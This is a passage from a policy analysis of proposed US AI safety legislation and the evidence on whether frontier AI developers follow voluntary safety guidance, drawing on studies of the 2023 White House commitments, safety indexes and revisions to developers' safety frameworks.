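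By then, attention had shifted to the Senate. Semafor's sources thought a bill from Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and Majority Leader John Thune was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027 (Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). A Senate draft reported four days later, probably the same bill, would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

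Two other senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, have proposed the strictest testing requirement. Developers above a computing threshold would have to submit their models to the Department of Energy before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that the two were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill.

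None of these proposals is known to have passed either chamber. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then lapses. Sponsors can reintroduce it in the next Congress, but it must go through the whole legislative process again.

### Should these duties stay in executive orders?

The best argument for executive orders is speed. Officials finished the 2026 framework 59 days after Trump asked for it. The FRONTIER Act would give large developers at least a year after enactment to publish their safety frameworks. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, support new legislation but warn that even agency rulemaking may be too slow for AI.

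Orders and guidance are also easier to correct than statutes. Biden set the 10^26 threshold as a temporary figure in 2023 and told the Secretary of Commerce to update it. California then put it into law, and the FRONTIER Act would do the same nationally, after which only Congress could lower it.

Mark and Scher argue that an agency would need new legislation to require developers to get approval before releasing their models, because courts expect Congress to clearly authorize decisions this important. In June, Commerce used export controls as a quick substitute, but the legal grounds were doubtful and Anthropic got no hearing.

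A statute would also make the work less dependent on who is president. NIST has to maintain the AI RMF by law under any administration, but AI 800-1 has no known final version more than two years after its first draft. Funding would be less certain even with a statute, because Congress would still have to appropriate any money it authorized for CAISI.

Congress could get much of the benefit of both statute and NIST guidance by putting powers, deadlines and appeals into law and leaving the test methods to NIST. The AI Risk Management Framework already works this way, since Congress required a framework and periodic updates but let NIST write the contents.

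For emergency orders, the FRONTIER Act would require the Secretary to apply any published test methods that bear on a risk before making a final finding. Methods that are voluntary for companies would then bind the government. But the Secretary could avoid this duty by publishing no methods, so Congress should require NIST to write them and keep them current.

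## Do developers follow voluntary guidance? The evidence

Whether Congress needs to turn voluntary guidance into law depends partly on what developers do without a law. Researchers have measured this in several ways, but "following" guidance can mean four different things. Suppose NIST recommends that outside experts red-team a model before release. A developer could:

1. say that it follows the recommendation
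2. publish a policy that promises such tests
3. carry out the tests
4. reduce harm, because the tests expose problems that it then fixes

Anyone can check the first two on a company's website. The tests usually happen in private, and showing that they reduced harm would require knowing what would have happened without them. No known study has shown that voluntary AI guidance reduces harm.

### The 2023 White House commitments

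Three months before he signed his AI order, President Biden secured eight voluntary commitments from seven AI companies. Nine more companies signed later. The commitments were separate from NIST guidance but included some of the same practices, such as red-teaming and protecting model weights.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For each of the 16 companies, they looked for evidence in material the company itself had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

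| Indicator | Companies with public evidence |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 of 16 |
| Report inappropriate uses | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Red-team for every risk the commitment lists | 2 |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Run a program to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

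Companies averaged 17% on protecting model weights, and eleven of them scored zero. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but only 17% fits the company scores it reports.) Wang and colleagues gave a zero whenever they found no public evidence, so a zero does not mean that a company leaves its weights unprotected. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and a company may have good security that it prefers not to describe. Some of the signatories also develop few models of their own.

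Other scoring choices made companies look better. Half of the companies made no audio or image models but still got full marks for labeling such content. Without the four indicators on labeling, the overall average falls to about 47%. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

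The study also has no baseline, so Wang and colleagues could not tell which practices companies adopted because of the commitments and which they would have adopted anyway. For example, every company reports what its models can do, but customers want that information with or without the commitments.

### Ratings of frontier developers in 2026

The latest broad rating is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence collected up to June 3 on 37 indicators. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed.

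The "risk assessment" area comes closest to measuring practice, because reviewers were supposed to judge companies' tests of their current models rather than their promises. The three leading companies each got a C+ in this area. The Future of Life Institute could not verify what companies reported about themselves, and only five of the nine answered its survey. Reviewers also chose their own weights for the indicators, so another panel could reach different grades from the same evidence.

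Some indicators measure a company's politics more than its safety practices. One is whether the company endorsed a call to ban the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A developer could test its models carefully and still reject that call.

The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause development if their models came close to certain danger limits. Some made pausing depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. That is a fair reading of the written pledges, but nobody outside the companies knows whether any of them would have paused under the old wording.

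Disclosure has also declined. The average score in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. The two averages are not strictly comparable because the index changed some of its questions and added companies, but individual cases also suggest a decline. Meta released no technical report for its flagship model Llama 4, and Google was so late with its documents on Gemini 2.5 that British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments, according to Stanford University (2025).

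### Safety frameworks before and after California's law

Twelve developers have published safety frameworks since a 2024 summit in Seoul. In these documents, a developer describes which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so most developers could improve a great deal by adopting existing practices. The scores cover only written promises, and a developer may do more or less than its framework describes.

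Since January 1, 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a justification when they materially change their frameworks. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of seven developers' frameworks. For each change to a commitment, Zhu asked whether a reader could learn about it from the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post.

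| Measure | Revisions before the law took effect | Revisions after |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that the developer's account did not clearly identify | 60% (92 of 153) | 67% (160 of 239) |
| Share of changes to existing commitments that weakened or removed them | 78% | 72% |

California's law therefore brought no visible improvement in how clearly developers explain their changes, but the sample is too small to rule out an effect. The first row compares three revisions with five, mostly by different companies, and the later group includes Naver, a South Korean company that the law may not cover. The row also leaves out xAI, which published no account of any of its four revisions.

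"Not clearly identify" is also a strict test, because it includes cases where a developer announced that a group of commitments had changed but didn't say how. If those cases count as disclosed, the overall share of hidden changes falls from 64% to 30%.

One change was to Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The old version gave "2x" as an example of a substantial acceleration over 2020–2024 rates. The new version refers only to "historical rates" and gives no figure, although the announcement described the capability levels as "sharpened".

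Across all twelve revisions that Zhu traced, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened or removed them. This figure excludes 173 commitments that developers added, some of which may be trivial. If those additions count as changes, the share that weakened or removed a commitment falls to about 48%.

AI models did most of the coding, and Zhu, who wrote the coding rules, settled the disputed cases. No second person coded the changes independently. Anthropic made the AI models, and its own framework is in the sample, so a human check would be worthwhile.

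### Who uses NIST's frameworks?

There is no known reliable adoption rate for the AI RMF. Surveys can show how many organizations report using a framework, but the available ones mostly cover related subjects:

- ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security staff, surveyed more than 1,800 privacy professionals for a report in January 2026. Asked what they use to manage privacy, 45% named NIST's Privacy Framework, which is voluntary, and 51% named the European Union's binding privacy law.
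- In a separate poll of more than 3,400 professionals, ISACA (2026) found that only 11% strongly agreed that organizations pay enough attention to ethical standards when they introduce AI.
- IAPP's *AI Governance in Practice Report 2025* (2025) covers how organizations set up AI governance programs. IAPP worked on it with Credo AI, which sells software for such programs.

The privacy figures suggest that a voluntary NIST framework can become almost as familiar as a major law. But using a framework can mean anything from running a full program to keeping a copy on file. These surveys also cover organizations in general, most of which use AI rather than develop it.

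NIST's Cybersecurity Framework dates from 2014, so it has a longer record. A federal agency leads the protection of each of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors, such as energy and finance. By February 2022, the lead agencies for only three sectors had determined how far their sectors had adopted the framework, according to GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2022).

The lack of data was already a problem in 2018, when officials quoted in a GAO report also titled *Critical Infrastructure Protection* blamed it partly on the framework being voluntary. Companies did not have to report whether they used it. Trade associations and universities had tried to count users but could not produce a figure for a whole sector. For GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2020), auditors asked 12 organizations that used the framework whether it had improved their security, but 12 interviews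 cannot show its effect on thousands of companies.

The Cybersecurity Framework is a good comparison for the AI RMF because both are flexible NIST documents for a very wide range of organizations, and neither comes with a duty to report. The government may therefore know no more about use of the AI RMF in 2031 than it knew about use of the Cybersecurity Framework in 2022. The comparison is less useful for frontier developers. There are only about a dozen of them, so researchers can read every framework they publish, but have trouble finding out what happens inside the companies.

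### What each study can show

| Evidence | Says it follows | Publishes a document | Carries out the practice | Reduces harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISACA survey | Yes | No | No | No |
| Stelling and colleagues | No | Yes | No | No |
| Zhu | No | Yes, including later changes | No | No |
| *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* | No | Yes | No | No |
| Wang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Partly, from companies' own accounts | No |
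| Future of Life Institute | Yes | Yes | Partly, from companies' accounts and outside reports | Partly, through test scores and incidents |
| GAO interviews on cybersecurity | Yes | No | Partly, from users' accounts | Users' opinions only |

The Future of Life Institute's assessment comes closest to measuring harm because it includes externally run safety benchmarks and a record of serious incidents. But it does not connect either the benchmarks or the incidents to whether a company followed any guidance. Across the industry, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 362 reported AI incidents for 2025, compared with fewer than 100 a year before 2022. But far more people used AI in 2025, so the number could have risen even if guidance had prevented many incidents.

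Better evidence of what developers do in practice would require someone to inspect their work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that outside assessments of whether developers comply with their own frameworks are still limited, partly because no standardized external audits exist.

### The case for voluntary guidance

Supporters of voluntary guidance can argue that it suits a science that is still developing. NIST can revise a guideline faster than a legislature can amend a statute. Developers know the most about how their models work and fail, and may share more if what they share won't become a legal requirement. A flawed test does less damage in a guideline than in a law, where companies must keep passing it after researchers have found the flaw. Wang and colleagues add that companies can try different approaches when they don't have to choose the one with the least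 legal risk.

Stanford HAI found that nearly all developers of seven leading models reported results on the same few benchmarks of general ability, but most entries for safety and responsibility benchmarks were blank. Only one model, Claude Opus 4.5, had results on more than two of the safety and responsibility benchmarks. Developers run other safety tests internally, but a legislature that wanted to require a standard test would have no obvious candidate. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state, European and voluntary approaches by the think tank CSIS, found that governments also disagree on key terms and on which developers to cover.

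The same reasoning does not excuse weak promises about management. Stelling and colleagues scored risk analysis, which depends on measurement, separately from governance, which covers matters such as who makes decisions and who audits them. If immature science were the main obstacle, developers should do much better on governance:

| Subject | Median developer | Best existing practice on every criterion |
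|---|---|---|
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |

The median developer scored 20% on governance, hardly better than on risk analysis, although copying the best practice would raise a developer's score to 75%. The median score for naming an executive responsible for risk was zero, even though this requires no new science. Seven of the twelve frameworks also scored zero on internal audit.

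Fast revision has had mixed results. Anthropic has published nine versions of its framework, revising it more often than any legislature could revise a law. Some of the weakened commitments may have been mistakes. But Stelling and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible correction from a lower standard without a list of the changes and the reasons for them.

### The case against

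Critics argue that companies comply selectively, and Wang and colleagues' results fit that claim well. Every company did what helps sell a model, but few showed evidence of the expensive or intrusive practices. Secrecy may explain part of this pattern, especially on security. It doesn't explain the low scores on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, because companies have every reason to advertise those rewards. The average score on that commitment was only 34%, and eight companies scored zero.

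Competition could also push a developer to skip costly tests, since a rival that skips them can release sooner. The evidence for this is indirect. Stelling and colleagues found that several frameworks measure risk relative to competitors, which would let the whole industry lower its standards together. The weakened pledges to pause are also consistent with competitive pressure. But no known study has compared what developers spend on testing before and after a rival's release, or shown that a developer skipped a particular test to save time.

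A third objection is that governments soften the wording to win agreement. The 2023 commitments were vague. Companies promised to work on "protecting children", for example, without any definition of what that required. But Wang and colleagues do not show that the White House started with stricter wording. NIST's changes to AI 800-1 are better evidence, because some of them weakened outside scrutiny after trade associations had warned about publishing details.

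California's fines for breaking a published framework also give developers a reason to promise less. In Zhu's data, the share of changes that weakened commitments fell slightly after the law took effect, but twelve revisions are too few to rule out that the fines led some developers to promise less.

This evidence supports voluntary guidance well for test methods but poorly for disclosure and management. Legislators could require a developer to name a responsible executive, list every change to its framework and let an auditor check whether it keeps its promises, all without writing a particular test into law. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens a commitment, which would have made the comparison of frameworks much easier.

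### What nobody can infer yet

High compliance would not prove that guidance works on its own, because developers have rarely been free of government pressure. When companies made their commitments in 2023, they said they intended to keep them until regulations on the same subjects took effect. They may have hoped that good behavior would delay those regulations or make them milder.

Pressure on developers became much more direct in 2026. The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that by December, a White House group called the SI Force had given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. Congress was considering three bills that would let the government block dangerous models. If every developer hires an auditor by the deadline, that will show that the threat of a mandate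 can change behavior, but not that developers would have hired auditors because NIST recommended it.

Low compliance with voluntary guidance does not prove that a mandate would work better. Wang and colleagues noted in 2025 that there was little evidence on the strengths and weaknesses of either approach. Federal agencies have also often been slow to meet binding AI requirements.

A fairer test of voluntary guidance would track a practice that NIST recommends, that no government has threatened to require, and that outsiders can observe. Researchers would record which developers followed the practice before NIST recommended it, then check again a year or two later. No known study has done this for any of NIST's AI documents.
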